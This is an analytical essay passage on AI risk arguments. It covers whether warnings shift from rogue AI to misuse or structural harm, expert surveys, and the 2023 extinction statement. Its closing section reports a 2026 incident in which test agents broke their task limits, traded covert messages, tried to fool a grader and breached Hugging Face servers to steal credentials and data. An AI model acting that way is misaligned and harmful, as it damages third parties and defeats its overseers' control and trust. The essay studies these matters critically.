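The University of Bath release also included a forecast that language models would be "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" as they grew. It was wrong about what AI would soon be able to do. Berti and colleagues cite, among other results, OpenAI's o3 scoring 87.7% on a test of PhD-level science questions, which is better than human experts do. They question how relevant the 2024 findings still are, given models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

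The study's forecast was about making models larger. Reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful attempts at a task, and to extra computation while the model is working on an answer. It may still be true that making the 2024 models larger would not have been enough. But that doesn't justify the reassurance people took from the forecast. Tayyar Madabushi had listed reasoning and planning among the "hazardous abilities" that people feared, and if they are hazardous, it matters little whether models acquire them unexpectedly or because a company has trained them to.

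Some of the team have continued to defend the underlying theory. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models and compared them with the untuned versions, which received examples in the prompt. The tuned models' performance on a task correlated significantly with that of the untuned ones. The researchers concluded that the original training data limits both kinds of model. Their main experiments used a model with 13 billion parameters, which was small even then, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable systems.

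In a version dated October 2026, Bonial and colleagues still deny that language models have advanced, human-like reasoning. They argue that a model extrapolates from patterns in its training data, and that the prompt directs it to the relevant ones. In one test they cite as evidence, children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82 at spotting a social blunder, while the best models scored 0.4. But those results date from 2023, and the models were from the Flan-T5 family, which is now very old.

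Bonial and colleagues limit their claims to models that only process text. They exclude agents and systems that use tools, because feedback and outside computation can greatly change what a model can do. This limit is sensible, but people who worry about dangerous agents are now mostly worried about the systems it excludes. Even if the theory is right about text-only models, it can no longer support a general claim that AI is under control.

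The forecast's failure removes one reason for thinking that AI could not seize power. It does not show that AI will, since a system can reason well without having unwanted aims.

### LeCun's comparison with jets

Yann LeCun's remarks in Seoul on 12 October 2026 differ from the other cases because he made them all himself at one event. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports that LeCun was there to discuss AI for industry. But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had been warning that AI might become uncontrollable, and people in the American industry were debating whether to slow its development.

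박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported LeCun's response for the Korean news site iNews24. The headline means roughly that LeCun calls AI domination of humanity science fiction and rejects the case for slowing down. In the article, his remarks come in this order:

1. AI taking over the world is only science fiction, and current AI is not clever enough to control humanity.
2. Outside mathematics and software development, current AI only reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated. Developers can also fine-tune language models so that they don't give dangerous answers.
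3. Developing AI is safer than making jets, provided that there are proper safety standards.
4. AI improves gradually and in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and dominate humanity.

The third remark sounds like a claim about safety in general, but it comes between remarks that are mostly about takeover. If LeCun meant that AI poses no great danger of any kind, his reasons don't support that claim. Gradual progress might give engineers time to keep a system under control, but it wouldn't stop a government from using that system against its own citizens. The comparison with jets has the same limit, because people can still use a reliable jet to drop bombs.

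However, LeCun fears for democracy if a few companies control AI, so he is unlikely to have meant that it poses no danger of any kind. He was more likely talking about accidents and loss of control, as he was when he compared AI with jet engines in his 2024 podcast interview. On this reading, three of the four remarks are about roughly the same danger. The other, about dangerous answers, concerns misuse, and he gives a separate reason for it.

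A charge of motte and bailey would fail here, because it is doubtful that LeCun asserted the bold claim, and there is no sign that he retreated from it and came back. 박 records no challenge between the remarks, and LeCun moves from jets back to takeover, not the other way round. The article omits the question he was answering, and a journalist may have shortened or rearranged his answer. It would be fairer to ask him which dangers he meant the comparison to cover.

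Even on the better reading, the argument depends heavily on the condition about safety standards. Jets are safe largely because regulators make manufacturers demonstrate their safety before they carry passengers. LeCun was arguing against a slowdown, but if AI companies had to meet standards like those in aviation, they might well have to slow down.

### What a survey of experts can show

A few public statements cannot show how often people go from denying rogue AI to saying AI is safe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of AI how far they agreed with nine statements. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI.) The table shows the average responses to the five most relevant statements, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

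| Statement | Share who agree | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
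| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Experts who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn AI off. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool" and contrasts it with "AI as an uncontrollable agent". These experts may have reasoned that AI will cause no catastrophe because it has no goals, but the correlation alone doesn't show this.

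But the survey mainly recorded which statements people accepted, not their reasons, so the correlation does not show that anyone reasoned this way. Someone might think AI will remain a tool because of how engineers build it, and think catastrophic risks are overstated because earlier predictions of technological disaster were wrong. General confidence in technology could also lead people to accept both statements without inferring either from the other.

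Another difficulty is that Field defines several technical terms in the paper but not "catastrophic risk". A respondent who took the term to mean AI takeover could reasonably infer that the risk is smaller if AI has no goals, but that inference is much weaker if the term also includes terrorism and dictatorship.

Some respondents clearly had both dangers in mind. One said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI is that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harms, such as growing inequality and the loss of a shared view of the world. Another was more worried about "evil corporations" than about evil AI.

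The correlations are also modest. Field draws a link between two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many people must hold one belief without the other.

An expert can consistently believe that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them, just as someone can think newspapers exaggerate the risk of house fires and still want electricians to worry about faulty wiring. Of the experts, 43% agreed with the first statement and 77% with the second, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. On average, people in industry and academics leaned towards agreement with both statements.

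Field suggests that some people are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety. Among people familiar with instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to protect itself, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already take the danger seriously are more likely to read about it, which could also explain the difference. The survey also included a small experiment in which respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and their opinions hardly changed. The result doesn't support Field's explanation, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

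The sample also makes the figures a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe. Field emailed 1,090 people, and only about 10% replied. The safety researchers, who made up about 9% of respondents, came mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

A better survey would ask separately about takeover, misuse and structural danger, and ask people for their reasons. If someone said that terrorists are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with AI because AI has no goals of its own, that would be evidence that denying rogue AI had led them to dismiss a different danger.

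## How warnings about rogue AI turn into warnings about other harms

In September 2023, Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie gave an interview about their disagreements with people who worry about rogue AI. All three were affiliated with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and had written the Noema essay on extinction with a fourth researcher. Their interviewer, Olivier Coutu, wanted other people in AI safety to understand the critics better.

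Coutu (2023) reports in *Disagreements over the prioritization of existential risk from AI* that Sridhar had seen people use a motte and bailey about who causes the harm. They would start with an AI that had its own goals, then switch to a human organisation using a powerful AI. Lajoie had a slightly different complaint. When Lajoie explained why extinction was not a great concern, people would bring up very bad but non-existential harms and imply that Lajoie was denying those too, although Lajoie accepted that AI could do all sorts of grave damage to society.

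The people Sridhar described changed the cause of the harm, while the people Lajoie described changed its severity. The three researchers preferred the term "rogue AI takeover" to "existential risk from AI" because they were wary of moving goalposts. The narrower term helps with both problems, since "rogue AI" specifies the cause and "takeover" specifies the outcome.

The interview can't show how common these switches are. Neither Sridhar nor Lajoie named or quoted the people involved, so readers can't check whether those people later went back to their claim about rogue AI, as a motte and bailey requires. Lajoie's critics may also have made an honest mistake. Some people who dismiss the risk of extinction, such as Marc Andreessen, dismiss most of the other harms as well.

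### Several routes to catastrophe

Safety advocates have a good reply to Sridhar. If AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, they can bring up any of them without changing the subject. A doctor who warns against smoking can likewise move from lung cancer to heart disease, and a patient who disproved the link with cancer would still have a reason to quit. In the notation of the first section, these advocates are defending "A or M or S".

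Many advocates openly list the ways AI could cause harm. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe four sources of risk and suggest separate remedies for each. All three were at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

| Source of risk | One way it could lead to catastrophe | Some suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Terrorists use AI to design a deadly pathogen | Better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models |
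| AI race | Competition pushes armies and companies to hand decisions to AI | Safety regulation, international coordination |
| Organisational risks | A company neglects security and a dangerous model leaks | Audits, stronger information security |
| Rogue AIs | A system pursues a flawed goal, seeks power and deceives the people overseeing it | Research on controlling AI, no open-ended tasks in high-risk settings |

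Only the last row is mainly about agent danger. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that its mechanisms are more speculative than those of the other three sources, and that some of the catastrophes they describe are incompatible with one another. A reader who rejects the rogue AI argument can therefore see what remains of the case. The categories overlap a little, since malicious use includes people who deliberately release uncontrolled agents, but Hendrycks and colleagues are clear about which danger they mean.

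AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, published a longer list in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024). It gives the premises of each argument and some objections. Only two of the ten are plainly about AI systems with their own goals. One is that highly competent agents with goals bad for humans will gain the power to achieve them, and the other is that AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals.

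Five more arguments don't need an AI that turns against anyone:

- People leave most decisions to AI because it makes them better, and so lose control of the future.
- Events move too fast for people to influence them.
- AI gives some people the power to create a future that most others would find terrible.
- AI speeds up the invention of dangerous technologies and puts them in more hands.
- AI intensifies competition, which can produce results that nobody wants.

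Another argument is that developers don't understand how their systems work, so powerful systems could have unintended effects on a huge scale. Those effects could come from unwanted aims or ordinary errors. The remaining two arguments are that AI will have very large effects and that experts are worried, and neither includes a route to catastrophe.

AI Impacts also gives an objection to the comparison with animals: elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Even if this objection succeeds, it doesn't affect the argument about dangerous technologies, because an "or" argument needs only one of its parts to hold. But the ten arguments are not all independent, and AI Impacts warns in a footnote that they often don't rest on separate scenarios or evidence.

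A long list also makes it hard for critics to know which argument to answer. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Matthew Barnett (2023) explained that his disagreements with many members of effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on AI safety, were spread over many parts of the standard argument, and that different audiences considered different parts important. He wanted to write a reply but first had to ask which version to reply to. Advocates can fairly expect a critic to answer more than one argument, but each advocate should be able to say which ones they rely on.

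### How the arguments changed

The list of routes has grown over time. In 2019 Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, traced the change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. The early case for AI risk, especially in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), began with the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving AI the goals people intend. It also assumed that superintelligence would probably arrive through a sudden jump in ability.

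Adamczewski argues that the early case depended heavily on this jump. It would let a single system get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and would prevent people from solving the alignment problem by trial and error. It would also make a "treacherous turn" more likely, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. If ability grew gradually, people would probably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail.

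Later arguments dropped one or both of these premises.

| Argument | Needs a failure of alignment? | Needs a sudden jump? | How bad the result would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* and other early work | Yes | Yes | Existential catastrophe is likely |
| Paul Christiano and Katja Grace: misaligned AI spreads through the economy and human values slowly fade | Yes | No | They leave open whether to call it existential |
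| Misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values | No | No | Rarely existential |

The arguments in the bottom row need fewer premises, so they are easier to accept, but they support a weaker conclusion. Adamczewski adds that people have generally worked out the newer arguments in less detail. That was true in 2019 but is less true now that there is so much research on misuse.

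Not everyone accepts that the argument needed a sudden jump in AI capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Several reviewers objected that the book assumes a jump, because without one developers could apply what they learn from weaker systems to stronger ones. The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for a sudden leap) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares expect alignment to fail even if progress is gradual, but finds their explanation inadequate. Yudkowsky and Soares are still warning about the same danger, which is that AI systems will kill people.

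Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, noticed the variety of arguments at a conference in 2019. He had thought they were different sides of one idea, but in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo (2019) counted at least six, each of which a person could believe without the others:

- An AI that relentlessly maximises almost any goal will seize control and destroy most of what people value.
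- Even if people knew exactly what they wanted an AI to do, they don't know how to make one that tries to do it.
- AI systems much like today's could come to run the economy, and their decisions could become too complex for people to correct.
- No human being can safely hold absolute power for very long, so even an AI that faithfully carried out one person's values could lead to disaster.
- People could misuse AI, for example to invent weapons or to keep a totalitarian government in power.
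- AI will have such large effects that it is worth trying to steer them.

The first three are mainly about AI systems with the wrong goals, while the next two are about the people who control AI. The last is so general that it could support work on almost anything.

Ngo thought this variety was weak evidence against the arguments. If people in a field keep the same conclusion while their reasons for it change, they may have started from the conclusion. But he also offered a comparison that he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, people could have feared deliberate use, accidental explosions, a much larger chain reaction than expected, or political instability. Campaigners with such different fears would still have been right to worry.

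The comparison is a good defence of safety advocates in general, but it doesn't support the specific claim about rogue AI. Some physicists on the American bomb project wondered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. It could not, even if other fears about the bomb were justified. Similarly, AI could turn out to be very dangerous even if the people who expected a takeover were wrong.

### Why the arguments changed

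Whether anyone moved the goalposts depends on why the arguments changed. When a reader objected that many of the supposedly new concerns were there from the beginning, Ngo suggested three explanations for the apparent change. New people may have joined the field because of the old arguments, then rejected them and developed others. The original advocates may have changed their minds. Or critics may have misread those advocates, who had emphasised some of their beliefs more than others. Ngo expected some mixture of the three, and thought the first two would be slight evidence against the importance of AI safety.

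A reader of Adamczewski's essay proposed a fourth explanation, that the field's boundaries had moved. Some people must have thought in 2010 that the main risk was bad people using AI, but nobody then counted them as part of the AI safety community.

It would be a motte and bailey if someone retreated to the newer arguments under pressure but still expected the confidence or funding that the old argument was supposed to justify. None of these explanations implies that by itself. If newcomers brought the new arguments, nobody retreated. Someone who stopped expecting the sudden jump and now worries about war has changed their mind.

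Ngo later came to see his six arguments as closer to three. He combined the three about wrong goals, and a strong version of the one about large effects, into a single argument that AI would become a second intelligent species and take control from humans. He also stopped regarding the danger of absolute human power as a problem for AI safety.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) provides some evidence that researchers changed their minds. The survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Of these, 69% had lowered their estimate of how likely the scenario most people remember from *Superintelligence* was since their first year in the field, so the arrival of newcomers cannot explain the whole shift. But the researchers were recalling their own earlier opinions, and they may have lowered this estimate only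 because they came to think some other catastrophe would happen first.

The main question in the survey was which catastrophe would be to blame. Respondents had to imagine that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option:

- A single AI system hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, leave people extinct or with no influence over the future.
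- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence.
- AI makes a war between humans much worse, and the deliberate actions of humans cause the catastrophe.
- People intentionally misuse AI in some other way.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. But respondents disagreed a lot. Each scenario was given 70% or more by at least one person, while 64% of respondents gave at least three of the options 10% or less. Their confidence in their answers was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

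The first three scenarios involve AI systems with the wrong goals, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. (The medians for the separate scenarios sum to less than that, because the median of a total generally differs from the sum of the medians.) A typical respondent therefore attributed about half of the existential risk from AI to something else. These researchers worked at places such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, which had done much to develop the case about rogue AI. The survey is more than six years old and predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what such researchers believe today, but it shows that many respondents already had more than one danger in mind.

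Clarke and colleagues also defined "due to AI" very broadly, counting any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. The researchers confirmed that they had intended to include such cases, but admitted that respondents may not have realised this. Another reader objected that the definition mixes the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little. The objection seems right for anyone using the result to choose a policy, because the remedy for too little AI is to build it faster.

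### When "or" becomes a motte and bailey

The doctor's argument about smoking works because quitting lowers the risk of both cancer and heart disease. Some AI policies also reduce more than one risk. Better security at AI companies makes it harder for criminals to steal a model and less likely that staff will leak one by accident. The three Mila researchers suggested that both camps could ask politicians for audits of AI systems, for systems whose workings people can interpret, and for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Advocates can support these measures without agreeing on which danger is greatest.

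Other policies only make sense as protection against agent danger. Suppose an advocate wants to stop companies from training more capable systems until they can prove that those systems will not pursue unwanted aims. A sceptic replies that there is little reason to expect AI to have such aims, and the advocate points out that terrorists could use AI to make a pathogen. That may be true, but it does not support the policy, because a perfectly obedient AI would pass the test and could still help the terrorists. If Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right that many alignment techniques make misuse easier, the policy could even help them.

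If the advocate then returns to the original proposal as though they had answered the objection, they are using a motte and bailey. They have defended the claim that AI could somehow cause a catastrophe, which is easier to defend than their original claim that governments should act as if AI systems themselves were likely to cause one.

A warning can also change meaning when people cite what experts believe. On its wiki, AI Impacts cites a large survey in which the median machine-learning researcher appeared to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%. AI Impacts sensibly treats this as general evidence that does not point to any specific scenario. An advocate who cites the figure as the probability of a rogue AI killing everyone is using it to support a claim the survey didn't test.

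Rogue AI might still deserve most of the effort even if it accounts for less than half of the probability of harm. One reason, given by Hendrycks and colleagues, is that oil spills and nuclear contamination don't resist being cleaned up, whereas a rogue AI might make backup copies of itself in case people tried to turn it off. Advocates could also argue that fewer people are working on rogue AI than on bioterrorism. These are legitimate arguments for putting rogue AI first, but they still require a reason to think that AI might go rogue at all, and the danger from terrorists can't be that reason.

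### The 2023 statement on extinction

The best-known warning about AI is a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories wanted the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them.

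The words "from AI" do not specify the cause. A rogue system could cause extinction, but so could a cult that used AI to design a pathogen. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan criticised the wording on the day it was published, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They called the phrase "risks from AI" ambiguous but thought it implied an autonomous rogue agent. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help would be far more likely to do any harm that a rogue AI might do, and would do it much sooner.

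That argument is convincing for most harms but weaker for extinction, because most people who want power also want to survive. One exception, cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people by releasing nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world.

The press release is closer to the rogue reading. It describes the danger as extinction from "advanced, future AI systems". In it, Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, separates the immediate risks of malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment from the threat that future AIs could pose to human existence. Its headline also makes a stronger claim than the sentence people signed. The signatories agreed that extinction from AI deserves priority alongside nuclear war, whereas the headline puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Someone could think a risk is much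 smaller than nuclear war and still want governments to work on it.

At least one signatory had not meant to warn of extinction. Two days later, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could wipe out humanity. He had read the sentence as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he considered equal effort on AI and future pandemics "a really low bar". The headlines surprised him, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". Michigan Public (2023) reported that another signatory, the robotics researcher Scott Niekum, told the American broadcaster NPR about threats ranging from near-term effects on minorities to long-term catastrophe.

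Richards, by contrast, told Coutu that he would have supported the sentence if it had merely called extinction from AI something that researchers need to consider. As in the Noema essay, he feared that making it a global priority would draw attention away from known harms, such as the use of biased models in mortgage decisions. The signatures are a poor guide to what people believe about the risk of extinction, since Schneier signed without believing in it and Richards rejected the wording although he supported research on it.

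Now suppose that someone uses the statement in the following argument:

1. Hundreds of experts agree that extinction from AI should be a global priority.
2. So AI systems may well escape human control and kill everyone.
3. So governments should pay for research on making AI pursue the goals people intend.

The second step doesn't follow, because the signed sentence covers any cause of extinction and Schneier signed it without expecting extinction from any cause. A sceptic might object to this step, and the advocate might reply that a terrorist with AI could start a pandemic. That reply is a good defence of the signed sentence, and the risk of such a pandemic is a reason to screen orders for synthetic DNA. But it gives no reason to believe the second step and very little support to the third. To argue from the signed sentence to the research, the advocate needs separate evidence that AI systems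 could develop dangerous aims and that people might fail to stop them.

The signatories did not commit this fallacy simply by signing. They hold different views, and Schneier, in his explanation, backed away from the stronger claim and did not return to it. Lazar and colleagues complained, more fairly, that the heads of AI companies had proposed regulations against future rogue AI that would increase their own power. If that is right, a policy meant to reduce agent danger could increase structural danger, which is all the more reason to ask which danger a policy is meant to reduce.

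### Warnings that keep the dangers apart

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and a co-author, avoids this shift from rogue AI to other harms by using a simple argument with two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. The paper then sorts the ways humanity might survive, each of which makes one of the premises false. Because the second premise is that AI systems themselves will destroy humanity, nobody can defend the argument by pointing to a dictator who uses AI.

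Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take the opposite approach in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (2025), a paper about what could follow if AI greatly accelerated technological progress. They discuss new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to seize resources in space, and digital beings whose interests might matter morally. They write that preparing for advanced AI is "not just about" ensuring that it is aligned. These dangers could all arise without a rogue AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do not present them as evidence that AI might go rogue.

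One reader complained that the paper has little practical value because it assumes that people can align or control a superintelligence, which nobody has established. If a rogue superintelligence is the most likely outcome, that is a good reason to work on preventing it before worrying about resources in space. But the reader has to argue separately that it is the most likely outcome, as MacAskill and Moorhouse's list makes clear.

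## The view that the two dangers cannot be separated

Some researchers doubt that the two dangers are separate. They expect many of the worst cases to involve harmful people and harmful AI systems at once. If they are right, someone whose warning moves from rogue agents to dictators and back may be describing a single series of events rather than switching between separate dangers.

### Misuse and misalignment from the outside

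In October 2024, Richard Ngo gave a short talk that he called a provocation. The other speakers disagreed about whether there were three or four types of AI risk, but all of them included misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) asked whether to drop the distinction between those two.

While AI is a tool, a person who misuses it does the harm themselves. Once AI becomes an agent, misusing it mostly means giving it a task to carry out on its own. After that, an AI following a criminal's orders may behave just like one pursuing its own aim. The two cases differ only in how they start, and Ngo doubts that threats should be classified by that difference.

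He argues that the technical work overlaps too. Monitoring what an AI does is much like monitoring what its users ask for. A model that behaves well at first but later misbehaves on its own is hard to detect for the same reason as a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted. One AI sending another a message that makes it misbehave is similar to a person "jailbreaking" a model, or talking it out of its restrictions.

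Ngo argues that, for governance, the type of actor matters more than whether it is human. He thinks armies have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, although people usually discuss these weapons as something terrorists might make with an open model. States would have powerful AI whether or not it was open, so open models might even help the defenders. Likewise, a misaligned AI on one server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that a major army uses throughout its forces.

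As a replacement, he proposes the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. He thinks outsiders usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. Some people fear small groups with AI and others fear powerful institutions with AI, and he hopes the idea will keep them from splitting into rival political camps.

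The idea fits attempts to seize power, but it doesn't cover most structural danger, which can arise without a group that shares a plan. The argument about biological weapons seems to show that misuse should be divided into more categories, not that it is the same as misalignment. The technical overlap is only partial, because monitoring can help with both problems but some alignment techniques may make misuse easier, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warned.

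### Harm that doesn't depend on who causes it

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, is interested in catastrophes that no single person or machine causes. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to run to completion whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front tends to choose the route, but the person in front can change.

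His main example, the "Production Web", is an extreme case of gradual disempowerment:

1. Technology companies sell software that helps managers make decisions. It is so good that managers can leave nearly all their work to it.
2. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so the software spreads through almost every industry. Later versions replace engineers and other workers.
3. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another, until together they need nothing from companies outside the group.
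4. They sell people a wealth of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing any harm. They also stop using ordinary money, so regulators lose track of them.
5. People eventually realise that the companies are not working towards human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and everyone depends on them.
6. The companies use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until nobody can survive.

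In a second version, engineers lose their work before managers do. In a third, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones give in or decline. Every version ends the same way, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure that rewards whoever produces faster, regardless of which jobs are automated first. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, added in a comment as tkgilbert that roles and market structure explain such failures better than the choices of particular firms.

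The Production Web involves both agent danger and structural danger. The companies' software has objectives that nobody chose or understands, and these turn out to be incompatible with human survival. But correcting the software at one company would not save anyone if its competitors then took its customers.

Critch also quotes an example from AI Impacts in which a man named Bob gets a great business while an AI with bad values gets control of the future. According to AI Impacts, this outcome requires both misuse by Bob and misalignment in the AI. Bob is a misuser only in a loose sense, since he wants to make money and not to do serious harm, but the example shows how misuse and misalignment can combine.

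One reader objected that the biggest problems are about agency and that the post distracts from them. This objection has some merit, because if all the companies' software reliably did what its owners wanted, the owners would presumably stop it before the drinking water ran out. Another reader, who admired the post, thought it assumed too much efficiency, because large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. That makes the story less likely, or at least slower.

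Even if the story is realistic, it does not show that the two dangers are the same. Critch compares looking at agents and looking at processes to studying the human body through chemistry and through biology. Looking at agents suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against human extinction, while looking at processes suggests reducing competitive pressure. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, which is a reason to consider them separately when deciding what to do.

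### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these ideas because the evidence is unusually detailed. OpenAI published a technical report in August and gave access to three outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

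OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit security flaws. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and was told that no other method would count. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards. It had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages on a service meant for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

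Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers. But they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they tried to fool it. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI was not checking transcripts for this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

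Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took credentials, copied some private data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also altered one of Hugging Face's private code collections, but the change never went into use.

OpenAI missed several warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in early July the agents overloaded the same software service and caused an outage, and that the investigation showed they had compromised it. OpenAI fixed some of the problems and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to Fortune (2026), it apparently did not know that its agents had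 attacked another company until Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

To Hugging Face, the attack looked much as Ngo had predicted. The company reported it to the police as the work of an autonomous AI agent, without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. The same defences would have helped whether or not the agents were obeying a criminal. But how the attack began mattered a great deal afterwards. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". If he is right, this was not misuse, though OpenAI may still be liable for the damage.

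The term "misaligned coalition" fits less well. The agents formed a large group and gained unauthorized access, but their goal was to pass a test, which hardly counts as grabbing power.

In some ways the attack resembled Critch's robust processes. OpenAI erased the agents' messages when it replaced the compromised service, but new agents began exchanging messages within a day of the restart. The agent that started the main message board later passed its notes and unfinished work to another agent that had the same task and more time. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon took part in it.

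However, Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one experimental model, so it is unsurprising that one could take over from another. The attack also faded after many agents suddenly stopped on 12 July, including all eleven that the investigators' AI tools had identified as its most important coordinators. Changing or properly isolating that one model would probably have prevented the breach, so under Shah and colleagues' test the harm was not structural.

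### "Exactly what they've been asked to do"

Yann LeCun blames the people who ran the test. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable". Michael I. Jordan told Cerf that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. He said OpenAI had let its agents do whatever they wanted and had encouraged them.

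The criticism of OpenAI's engineering is well founded. In OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products reduced agents' tendency to break into infrastructure by more than 99%. The company chose to run a dangerous test without those protections and continued it after an alert.

But if "asked" means "instructed", LeCun's description of the agents is wrong. The instructions allowed only one method, and the agents often recognised that they were going beyond it. One wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another accepted that the attack was out of scope, but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. At least one agent decided not to join because the activity was malicious. This difference between the agents would be hard to explain if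 attacking Hugging Face had been their task.

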